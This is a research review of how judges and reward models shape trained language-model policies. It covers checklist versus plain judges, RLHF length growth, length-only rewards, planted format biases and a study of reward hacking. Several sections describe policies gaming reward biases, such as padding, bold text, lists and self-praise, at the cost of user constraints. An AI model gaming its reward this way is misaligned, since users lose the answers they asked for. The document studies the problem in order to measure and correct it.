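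The checklist judge had checking programs, which are good at the kind of constraint that IFEval tests. They probably covered only a small share of the items, since the researchers told the model that wrote them to decline about 95% of the time. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a policy with the checklist but without the programs. On FollowBench, the policy trained with the plain judge satisfied every constraint 70.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the checklist without programs and 75.3% for the checklist with programs. Most of the checklist's advantage on FollowBench therefore remains without the programs. The researchers did not report an IFEval score for the policy trained without programs, though IFEval is where the programs would probably matter most.

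Those FollowBench results are odd when broken down by constraint type. The programs check only syntax and format, yet removing them raised adherence to format constraints from 64.0% to 68.7% and lowered adherence to content constraints from 66.4% to 55.2%. Nothing in the method explains this, so the category scores are probably noisy. Skywork training lowered adherence to content constraints from 60.0% to 52.8%, but the probable noise makes this weaker evidence of constraint neglect. Viswanathan and colleagues speculate that checklists teach a policy to attend to the whole instruction, while other judges may reward attention to part of it.

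Every checklist also contained a universal requirement, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request "without excessive or off-topic information". The researchers added it after early policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. It penalises overshoot on every prompt, including those with no stated limit. If the checklist policy kept to word limits better, this requirement could be the reason, and the prompt-specific items might have contributed nothing. However, both judges were probably told to penalise padding, because the scoring instructions for checklist items warn against excess content and the plain judge used nearly the same instructions. The remaining difference is that only the checklist judge scored padding as a separate item with a guaranteed weight.

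The two policies also trained on different pairs, drawn from different subsets of a common pool of prompts. For the checklist judge, the researchers kept pairs that differed strongly on at least one item. They do not describe how they selected pairs for the plain judge, but it gives only one score per answer, so they could only have used the overall difference. A further experiment suggests that this matters little. With checklist scores throughout, selecting pairs by the overall difference or by the largest difference on one item gave similar results on FollowBench and InFoBench, unless the researchers discarded most of the data. They did not repeat the test on IFEval.

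The result for the simpler checklist is the hardest to explain in terms of constraints. The 72B model wrote this checklist by turning the prompt into questions, without seeing any sample answers. A checklist made this way tends to restate what the user asked for, so it should be ideal for catching broken constraints. Training with it gave good results on InFoBench, but strict accuracy on IFEval still fell to 69.5, barely above the plain judge's 68.9. If the plain judge's policy broke more constraints because the judge overlooked them, listing the constraints should have helped more than this. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the checklists built from sample answers were more detailed and objective, or that they gave an already well-trained policy more new information. The result could also be due to noise.

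The plain judge may also have been uninformative without being biased. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. When the same model scored the two answers on checklist items, they received 95.2 and 0. A judge that gives full marks this readily will produce many arbitrary labels, and training on them might erode a skill without pushing the policy in any particular direction. The judge would still be responsible for the fall, but because its scores lacked information, not because it preferred violations.

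Training on the same pairs, with the chosen answer in each picked at random, would separate these possibilities. If strict accuracy fell to about 69 in that run too, the drop would be a general effect of this kind of training, which the better checklist happened to offset. If it stayed near 72.5, something in the plain judge's labels must have caused the original drop. Yue and Vance included a control of this type, but Viswanathan and colleagues did not.

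### A larger fall with no judge

In another run, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting policy to imitate answers by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Strict accuracy fell from 72.5 to 64.1, nearly twice as much as it fell under Skywork. No judge compared answers in this run, so a rise in violations after tuning is not enough to show that a judge caused it.

The comparison is a limited control because imitation moves the policy towards another model's answers, whereas in the DPO runs both answers in each pair came from the policy itself. The two methods can reduce adherence in different ways, so we can't infer from the 8-point fall how much DPO would reduce it with a perfect judge. The fall does show that this starting policy had some adherence that further training could reduce. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the base version of the model, which had not been instruction-tuned, on WildChat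 answers, its strict accuracy rose from 30.5 to 33.5. Imitating a larger model also lowered IFEval scores in the Olmo experiment described earlier, so the fall is not unique to Qwen.

### What the loose scores add

Strict scoring checks the answer as written, while loose scoring also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes asterisks or the first or last line. Zhou and colleagues chose these edits so that an answer would not fail because of an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" or a closing such as "Hope it helps."

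Every answer that passes the strict check also passes the loose one, so the loose score minus the strict score is the share of answers that fail as written but pass after the edits. The share that fails with or without the edits is 100 minus the loose score.

| Policy | Passes only after edits | Fails even after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Skywork | 7.8% | 24.2% |
| ArmoRM | 3.6% | 26.2% |
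| Four-rating judge | 2.4% | 28.5% |
| Plain 72B judge | 4.1% | 27.0% |
| 72B judge with checklist | 4.7% | 22.7% |
| Imitation of a larger model | 2.8% | 33.1% |

The Skywork policy's loose score rose from 75.0 to 75.8, while its strict score fell from 72.5 to 68.0. Across IFEval's 541 prompts, answers that pass only after the loose score's edits rose from about 14 to about 42, and answers that fail even with the edits became slightly rarer. This suggests that the policy learned to add something to otherwise compliant answers, such as a friendly opening line, a closing offer of help or bold type. A user who asked for an answer entirely in quotation marks would notice the opening line, and a strict program would reject the answer, but a judge of overall quality might well reward it.

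That is an inference from two totals, which also allow another reading. These programs count everything up to a line break as one line, so a line can be a whole paragraph. Removing the last line therefore also lets an answer pass if it exceeds its word limit by one closing paragraph or has one bullet point too many, so the totals can't distinguish mild overshoot from added wrapping. Serious overshoot should increase the number of answers that fail regardless, and that number did not grow. But longer answers could also have met more of IFEval's minimum lengths, which would have offset some broken maximums in the count.

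AlpacaEval scores hint indirectly that the Skywork policy did write more. In this benchmark, a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and a length-controlled version of the score estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. This correction raised the starting policy's win rate from 33.5 to 36.2, as one would expect if its answers were shorter than the reference answers, but lowered the Skywork policy's from 44.8 to 41.5, which suggests its answers were longer. Viswanathan and colleagues do not report the lengths themselves.

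The plain judge's policy had probably not grown longer in its answers, since the correction raised its win rate from 28.8 to 33.4, a bigger increase than for the starting policy. Yet its strict accuracy fell nearly as much as the Skywork policy's, and more than half of that drop came from answers that no edit could fix. For the four-rating judge's policy, the whole drop came from such answers. The three judges led to similar totals on strict IFEval, but seemingly in different ways, so a single explanation such as "judges like long answers" is unlikely to cover them all.

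### Noise and missing measurements

Viswanathan and colleagues note that their trained models showed moderate variance on IFEval and that slight differences are probably noise. The gap between the plain judge and the checklist judge is 20 of the 541 prompts. Whether chance could easily explain this gap depends on how many prompts one model passed and the other failed. If there were 80 such prompts, with 50 favouring the checklist and 30 the plain judge, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If there were 160, split 90 to 70, the figure would be about 13%. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs with the same judge, and the researchers report only one score per judge.

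The four falls under judges without a checklist are all measured from the same starting score of 72.5, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. If the starting policy was somewhat lucky on this benchmark, all four would look like falls. The checklist's advantage over the plain judge does not depend on that score and appears on all three constraint benchmarks, which makes it the most credible result in the study.

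The researchers did not measure any judge's reward gap, so the link between judge and violation remains a guess even where the policies clearly differ. With DPO, one could easily measure it by taking the training pairs in which a program finds that one answer satisfies a constraint and the other breaks it, and counting how often each judge chose the violating answer. A share near one half would mean that the judge's choices did not depend on the constraint, and a share well above one half would mean that its labels rewarded violations. Programs that could check the answers already existed for some of the checklist items.

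They also did not count upper limits separately, so it is unknown how many of the extra violations were overshoot. Filling both gaps would take fairly little compute. Each policy took about three hours to train on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Scoring with the checklist judge takes longer, about 92 hours, but using three attempts per item instead of 25 cut that to 32 hours with comparable results on IFEval. The published version of the study comes with the checklists, models and code. It also reports that checklist feedback improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, so the method's benefits are not limited to Qwen. This does not show whether a plain judge would have damaged those models.

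### An earlier swap between reward models

Comparing judges by their sensitivity to the instruction is an older idea. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reward models could match answers to the right instruction. It paired similar instructions that need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour models. For the additive question, a reward model should score "red, green, and blue" higher than "cyan, magenta, and yellow".

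Averaged over four datasets, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA picked the right answer for an instruction 53.6% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 82.8%. When given an answer and asked to pick the instruction it belonged to, the reward models scored 49.4%. On the ordinary test of choosing the answer that people preferred, they scored 75.6%. Additional training on the contrasting pairs raised the two matching scores to 64.2% and 62.9% but the ordinary score only to 76.6%, so the ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem or the improvement.

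Shen and colleagues then used PPO to train two policies on questions from the Stack Exchange forums, one with a standard reward model and one with a more consistent one. Human raters scored answers to 500 test questions. Usefulness was 50.9% with the standard reward model and 57.8% with the more consistent one, a statistically significant difference, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly differed. It is not entirely clear how the second reward model was trained. The main text says it learned from contrasting pairs, but an appendix names a different method, which replaced words in the training answers with synonyms and improved consistency much less.

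This was an early demonstration that changing the reward model changes the trained policy. It also came closer than later work to varying one relevant property of the judge, its sensitivity to what the user asked. However, the questions had no word limits or format rules, and the researchers did not count constraint violations. Raters could accept an answer only if it contained no redundant information, which is related to overshoot, but the same verdict also depended on whether the answer had serious errors or failed to address the question.

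## Length growth in RLHF and the length-only reward

Answer length is easier to trace to a reward than usefulness is, because a program can count the tokens in every answer. By 2023, most groups that had used RLHF to make policies more helpful had reported longer answers afterwards. Singhal, Xu, Goyal and Durrett investigated the cause of this growth in a study first released in October 2023 and published in revised form in 2024. They changed the judge and the training procedure separately, and also trained policies with a judge that measured only length. The models are old, but the design is still useful for tracing a behaviour to the reward.

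### Longer answers on three datasets

Singhal and Xu trained a reward model on each of three sets of preference pairs, then used PPO to train a policy against each reward model. Every policy started as a supervised fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B.

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to general questions, and human annotators chose the better answer in each.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
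- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, with prompts designed to make one of them worse, so no person judged them.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean answer length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

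The Stack figure probably understates the growth. Singhal and Xu cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so a mean of 257 implies that nearly every answer reached the cap. They mention that policies trained on Stack tended to keep writing without stopping.

### Splitting the reward gain by length

PPO also raised the reward models' scores, and on all three datasets longer answers scored higher. The trained policy might have learned to write better answers at any given length. Or it might have written much the same answers as before, only more of the long ones, which already scored well. Singhal and Xu separated the two with a bucket analysis:

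1. Sort the answers of both policies into buckets by length, each 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the starting policy's mean score from the trained policy's.
3. Average these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to the number of answers in it from both policies together.
4. Divide the result by the overall gain in mean score. This gives the share of the gain that is not due to length.

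An invented example with two wide buckets shows the arithmetic. Each policy answers 100 prompts.

| Bucket | Answers, starting policy | Answers, trained policy | Mean score, starting policy | Mean score, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Long | 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The starting policy's overall mean is 0.20 and the trained policy's is 0.92, a gain of 0.72. Short answers improved by 0.2 and long ones by 0.1. Each bucket holds 100 of the 200 answers, so the weighted average improvement is 0.15, about 21% of the total gain. The other 79% came from writing long answers more often.

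In the real data, the share of the reward gain not due to length was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers therefore scored hardly better than the starting model's answers of the same length. Stack answers were already close to the length cap and had little room to gain reward by growing, so the higher figure there does not show that its reward model favored length less. Singhal and Xu also suspect that other features affect reward more on technical questions.

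Tripling the KL penalty reduced the total gain on WebGPT from 0.82 to 0.20 and raised the share not due to length to 15%. On the other two datasets, that share was 57% and 19%, close to the original values. Weaker optimization thus gave smaller gains, with roughly the same proportion due to length.

The phrase "due to length" slightly overstates what the method can show, because the analysis counts anything that tends to accompany length, such as extra facts, as length. In one sample, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent a paragraph explaining why a magnet cannot sort glass, cups or salt. The second answer is both correct and much longer, and the bucket analysis cannot show whether correctness or length earned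 it the higher score.

Matched pairs avoid this problem. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use them in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* to test whether length explains individual preferences. They take a pair in which the reward model favours the longer answer, rewrite one answer several times to change its length while keeping its meaning, and score the pair again with each rewrite. If the preference reverses in more than half of the rewritten pairs, they attribute it to length. Without such a test, the bucket analysis shows only that the gain in reward came with a shift towards longer answers. Attributing the gain to length itself requires separate evidence.

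### Rewarding length and nothing else

To find out how much length alone could achieve, Singhal and Xu replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of answer y, and L is a target length chosen for each dataset. If the target is 150 tokens, an answer of 75 tokens gets 0.5, one of 150 gets 1, and one of 225 gets 0.5. The formula uses neither the question nor the content of the answer, so it is a completely adherence-blind judge that strongly favors longer answers up to the target.

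Under the idealised training formula described earlier, two answers of equal length would keep their relative probabilities, because they get the same reward. The trained policy should therefore write the same mix of answers at each length as the starting policy, and only the frequency of each length should change. A real network may depart from this, but a length-only reward does not favour a better answer over a worse one of the same length.

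Singhal and Xu compared the trained policies with their starting policies on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, picked the better answer.

| Win rate against the starting policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

With 500 prompts, each of these rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two kinds of judge. In these settings, a reward based only on length reproduces the apparent improvement from ordinary RLHF.

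This does not establish that the learned reward models worked through length. Two policies can beat the same opponent equally often for different reasons. One may write longer answers, while the other writes answers that are both longer and more relevant. Comparing the two trained policies directly would have been more informative. The bucket analysis suggests that the WebGPT reward model worked mainly through length or something correlated with it, but on Stack, about half of the reward gain arose within buckets, where a length-only reward would hardly vary.

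Language models that compare answers can also favour longer ones, and the panel of simulated annotators may have done so. If it did, part of the improvement for both kinds of policy came from that preference rather than from better answers. Length-controlled scores, like the one AlpacaEval uses, partly correct for this. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes the version in the Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark, which fits a statistical model to the pairwise verdicts with one term for each policy's strength and another for the relative length of the two answers. Such a correction might remove most of the gain in the win rates above. It might also remove some credit that longer answers deserve, since it too relies on natural answers, in which length and content vary together.

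A length-only reward stops being sufficient when training runs longer. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained LLaMA-2-7B with a reward of one point per 100 words and no target length. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's answers with a 34-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human preferences. Its scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then kept falling, while the length reward continued to rise. Singhal and Xu had trained for at most 400 steps, which Kim and Seo think is why the earlier work showed only the improvement. The missing target may also matter, because a reward with a target length doesn't increase once answers pass it.

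Kim and Seo then added factors to the reward one at a time. Multiplying the reward by the share of distinct three-word sequences, which discourages repetition, made the eventual fall much smaller. Also multiplying by the answer's relevance to the question avoided the steep fall. In their final version they rewarded length only on open-ended questions, because they expected a general length reward to do harm on prompts that call for a constrained or factual answer. This is close to the worry about word limits, although they did not sort prompts by whether they stated one.

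### Changing the training procedure or the judge

If the reward model causes the length growth, changing the reward model should affect the growth more than adjusting PPO does. Singhal and Xu tried both and recorded the mean answer length in tokens each time.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| *Changes to PPO* | | | |
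| KL penalty three times as strong | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rewards rescaled in each batch | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Long answers left out of the updates | 127 | failed | failed |
| Penalty on length | failed | failed | 72 |
| *Changes to the reward model's data* | | | |
| Pairs balanced by length | not reported | 148 | 82 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Pairs filtered by confidence | 141 | 244 | 97 |

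"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. None of the successful changes to PPO brought the length back to its starting value, and all of them lowered the reward model's score compared with ordinary PPO. The simulated annotators also preferred the ordinary PPO policy in every case, though some margins on WebGPT were small.

These runs are a weak test of whether PPO contributes to the growth. A stronger KL penalty reduces the pressure on the policy, and rescaling the rewards also changes it. In the simple cases covered by the drift formula, a judge that scores long answers higher still lengthens answers under lighter pressure, but by less, and this is mostly what happened. The length penalty arguably changes the judge, since it alters the score the policy receives. Leaving long answers out of the updates is the only change that acts on the update itself, and it worked on only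 one dataset.

Balancing the training data acts on the judge more directly. Singhal and Xu grouped the training pairs by the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected answer. They then discarded pairs until, for example, the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it was 20 tokens shorter. In the remaining data, the longer answer is no more likely to be preferred than the shorter one.

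On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting policy and 109 fewer than the ordinary PPO policy. Annotators preferred its answers to those of the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, even though they may have liked long answers themselves. Both runs used the same starting policy and algorithm, so whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward model.

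On RLCD, the reward model still scored longer answers higher after balancing. Singhal and Xu measured a correlation of 0.62 between length and score across eight answers to the same prompt. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 82 tokens, down from 94 but well above the starting 59, and the annotators preferred it to the ordinary PPO policy only 44% of the time.

Singhal and Xu looked for the reason by following the reward models through several passes over the training data. For most pairs, the difference in score stayed close to zero, so the reward models had learned little from them. When a reward model scored one answer clearly higher, it was usually the longer one, even when that ranking was wrong. They conclude that a small set of easy, length-related pairs can dominate what a reward model learns. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more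 accurate.

Length bias also persists in newer reward models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward for a standard reward model whose training data had no explicit preference for length. The paper's debiasing method lowered the correlation only to 0.468.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough substitute for the missing WebGPT result. It repeats the balancing on WebGPT with another model, Vicuna-7B. The starting policy's responses averaged 198 tokens. Training with an ordinary reward model raised the average to 261, while training with a balanced reward model lowered it to 125. As on Stack, changing the reward model's training data moved the length from above the starting value to below it.

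However, GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 45% of quality comparisons and the balanced policy's in 25%, with ties in the rest. Bu and colleagues argue that balancing overcorrects, because some questions warrant a long answer. Their balanced reward model had a correlation of −0.11 with length, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary one, so balancing may have replaced a preference for long answers with a mild preference for short ones. This hardly weakens the causal evidence, since the length of the policy's answers followed the judge's preference in both directions.

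### Are reward models the dominant source?

Singhal and Xu conclude that reward models are the dominant source of length bias in RLHF. The balancing results are the best evidence for this, and a smaller experiment supports them. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, which are often short refusals, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. The same algorithm, PPO, did not lengthen the answers when it used this reward model, although they eventually began to look strange in other ways.

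The study calls reward models the "dominant" cause of length growth, but it compares them only with a handful of adjustments to PPO. Because all runs on a given dataset began from the same policy, the results cannot show how much of the growth depends on what pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already made likely. According to the formula for drift, growth requires both a length preference in the judge and a starting policy that already varies in length. Other algorithms may add another cause. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the loss function itself can favor some lengths.

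It is also unclear how much of the length growth comes from the reward model and how much from the preference data. DPO, which uses no separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens, which suggests that the preference pairs are a common origin. But the longer answer won only 56% of the WebGPT pairs, and such a mild imbalance can hardly explain a reward model whose gains came almost entirely from length. Reward models seem to have exaggerated a pattern in their data, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues later found for lists and jargon. This distinction matters little for deciding whether the judge caused the growth, but more for correcting it, because cleaning the data did not fix the RLCD reward model.

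A change meant to remove one bias may also alter other behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer, with four training runs at each setting. The largest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. It also raised mean stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting level, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty raised stated confidence because hedging takes up words and reward models tend to penalise it.

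Balancing could have similar side effects. It also discards pairs, leaving the reward model less training data, and Singhal and Xu found that it lowered accuracy. The comparison on Stack therefore shows that changing the judge caused the change in length, but not quite that the preference for length was the only relevant difference. A reward model trained on an equally small random subset of pairs would be a useful control.

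Length still grows in recent systems, but the cause may not be the same. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), it grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for Qwen3-8B. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), most of the added length was in the model's reasoning, which the judge never scored. Bu and colleagues report no such length growth for some combinations of model and data in preliminary tests.

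### From longer answers to broken limits

The prompts in Singhal and Xu's experiments set no length limit, so the drift toward longer answers broke no constraint, and some users may have welcomed it. Whether the same drift would produce violations depends partly on where a limit is set. On RLCD, the mean length rose from 59 to 94 tokens, or very roughly from 45 to 70 words. Many of the longer answers would break a 50-word limit that the typical starting answer met, but few answers from either policy would break a 200-word limit. Violations also depend on whether the trained policy responds to a stated limit. It may have learned only a longer default length, which a user's request for brevity overrides.

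The missing measurement would be easy to make. Researchers could add maximum word counts to the held-out prompts, sample several answers to each prompt from the starting policy and every trained policy, and count the violations with a program. They should choose limits that the starting policy breaks about half the time, because drift is easiest to see at that rate. LLaMA-7B may be a poor choice of model because it might already break nearly every limit before PPO, which would leave little room for it to get worse.

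The most useful comparison would be between the Stack policies trained with the ordinary and balanced reward models, which averaged 257 and 148 tokens when given no length limit. If the policy trained with the ordinary model broke many more limits than the other, and more than the starting policy, the judge's effect on length would have carried over to violations. If both kept to the limits equally well, the growth would be confined to prompts that leave the length open. Giving the policies the same prompts without the limits would show whether a policy that broke a limit had ignored it or had shortened its answer too little.

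That comparison tests only whether a habit learned on prompts without limits spreads to prompts with them. Later experiments use explicit limits, but these judges never had to score an answer against one. To test whether they would reward violations directly, researchers would also have to put limits in some of the training prompts and measure the reward gap on the starting policy's answers when the judge can see the limit. The length-only reward would then be a natural benchmark, because it gives an answer the same score whatever limit the user sets. A learned reward model that reads the prompt should produce fewer violations than a length-only reward that pushes answers to a similar length. If it produced just as many, its ability to read the limit would have made no difference to the policy.

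## Planting a known bias in the reward

Researchers who study a natural judge must work out what it prefers before they can test how those preferences affect a policy. Singhal and Xu skipped that step with their length-only reward because they wrote the preference themselves. But their formula replaced the whole judge, and nobody trains a real assistant that way. With a *planted bias*, experimenters instead add one preference to a working judge and train the same starting policy with and without the added preference.

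No other design gives stronger evidence of causation. The experimenters know which feature the altered judge favours, roughly how strongly, and when the preference entered the pipeline. If the policy trained with the altered judge writes more lists than the policy trained with the original, the added preference is responsible, unless the difference is due to chance variation between runs. Experimenters can also vary the strength of the preference and see whether the behaviour changes with it. A judge that naturally favours lists probably also favours long and well-organised answers, and experimenters can't strengthen one of these preferences while holding the others constant.

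Experimenters can add the bias directly to the score, or they can put it in the preference data and let the reward model learn it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on preference labels with a gender bias, and the models reproduced most of it.

### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted preferences for bold text and for lists. They collected answers from seven chat models, kept those that used bold text or lists, and made a copy of each with that formatting removed. In the biased training pairs, they labeled the formatted answer as better than its plain copy. The two had the same content, so only the format could explain the label.

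The researchers mixed these pairs into data from UltraFeedback, a set of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They first deleted every ordinary example that contained the format, so that the rest of the data would not teach the preference directly. Then they trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 matched pairs per format, where an unbiased judge would choose the formatted answer half the time.

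| Biased pairs added to the data | Bold answer preferred, after adding bold pairs | List answer preferred, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs that the researchers selected from UltraFeedback, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. The first 100 list pairs produced most of the preference for lists, while the preference for bold text grew slowly and then jumped between 250 and 500 pairs. Each figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the rise from 57.5% to 61% could be chance, but the rise to 88% is too large to be chance.

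The researchers made the test pairs in the same way as the planted ones, which may make these results look better than they should. Removing a list can leave an awkward sentence, and a reward model might learn to detect that awkwardness as well as the missing list. Policies are a better test because they write their own answers.

### From the reward model to the policy

In their first training experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy generated five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. They then used DPO to train the policy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt. They did this with four reward models. The unmodified one was trained only on the filtered data, and the other three were also trained on bold pairs, list pairs or both.

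All four trained policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting policy, even the one trained with the unmodified reward model. The starting policy already used bold text in about 43% of its answers and lists in about 57%. Comparing only the starting policy with a biased-judge policy would therefore overestimate the effect of the planted pairs. The relevant comparison is between the trained policies. As expected, adding bold pairs led to more bold text than the unmodified reward model did, and adding both kinds of pair led to more of both formats.

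Training with the unmodified reward model made lists more common, even though the model scored the list version higher in only 51% of matched pairs. One likely reason is that the policy's better answers also tended to contain lists, so rewarding their content would make lists more common even if the list format itself earned no reward.

The second experiment compared three training methods, all starting from a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model that rarely used bold text. Ordinary (offline) DPO labels one batch of answers from the starting policy. Iterative DPO splits the same prompts into three rounds and collects fresh answers from the current policy in each. PPO also scores fresh answers as training proceeds. The table adds two policies that other groups trained from the same starting policy, using their own reward models.

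| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, planted biases | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO, planted biases | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO, planted biases | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Another group's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Another group's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Iterative DPO increased bold text far more than offline DPO did, although the reward model scored the same number of answers in both. This is partly because DPO can reward bold text only if at least one of the five answers to a prompt contains it. When 0.4% of answers contain bold text, about 2% of prompts have such an answer, assuming the rate is the same for every prompt. After one round of iterative DPO, the policy used the formats about as often as the offline DPO policy did. When 4.2% of answers contain bold text, about 19% of prompts have such an answer,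 so the next round has roughly ten times as many chances to reward it. Lists were common from the start and gained less from the extra rounds.

The methods also differed in how far they let the policy move. In iterative DPO, the researchers updated the reference policy after each round, which reset the penalty for moving away from it. The PPO runs began with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Although the coefficients do not have quite the same effect in the two algorithms, these differences mean the comparison does not isolate fresh answers as the cause.

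The reward model in these runs preferred bold text in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%, but iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of a list by only 3.4. Under the idealised drift formula, equal score gaps would multiply both odds by the same factor. Win rates don't measure the size of a bonus, so the reward model may have given bold text a much larger one than lists. Alternatively, many prompts may have left little choice about using a list.

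A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues used only biased reward models in these later runs. Without a policy trained by the same method on the unmodified reward model, it is unclear how much of the growth the planted pairs caused. A policy can use bold text often even when nobody has deliberately biased its reward model. One of the other groups' policies did so in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the experiment. Its reward model may have had a strong natural preference for bold text, as many do.

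A general loss of skill probably doesn't explain the change in format. After iterative DPO, the policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, and its coding score hardly changed. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, so a developer watching that benchmark would have seen only improvement.

The experiment shows that a preference in the data can pass through a reward model into a policy's style. It does not show that the policy breaks constraints, because the researchers did not test prompts that forbade lists or bold text. A policy that uses lists by default may still leave them out when a user asks it to.

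### A planted bonus and a count of constraint violations

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring that. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts, and tested the resulting policies on IFBench, where programs check the constraints. During training, a prompted language model scored each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers then added a bonus:

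biased score = ordinary score + 0.5 × b.

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular output structure, blessing phrases and praise of the answer itself. Each run used one bonus, except for a control run that used none. The ordinary judge presumably has biases of its own, but they are the same in every run.

The policy did not exploit the bonus for blessing phrases on these prompts. The table shows the other runs. Its last column is for Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

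| Policy | IFBench, strict accuracy | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a particular structure | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Training without a bonus slightly improved constraint adherence, while training with any of the three exploited bonuses made it worse. The starting policy, prompts and algorithm were the same, so this is the most direct evidence so far that a bias in the judge can cause constraint violations. The results also show why violations need to be counted with a program, since the self-praising policy broke the most constraints but had the best Arena-Hard score in the table.

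The differences are modest. IFBench has 300 prompts, so the self-praising policy failed 29 more of them than the policy trained without a bonus, and each of the other two failed 18 more. A difference of 18 could be due to chance. All three comparisons also depend on the same control run. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, lists the experiment among several that rest on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

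The planted bias also did not reward violations directly. It rewarded self-praise, which breaks no constraint by itself but adds words and can displace a closing phrase that the user required. The bonus may also have made constraints less important. Wang and colleagues count an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success, so a bonus of 0.5 is large. An answer that scores 0.4 on the criteria gets 0.9 with self-praise, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without it. Either mechanism would raise violations, but only the added words would be overshoot. The benchmark totals do not separate upper limits from other constraints, so they cannot show which mechanism operated.

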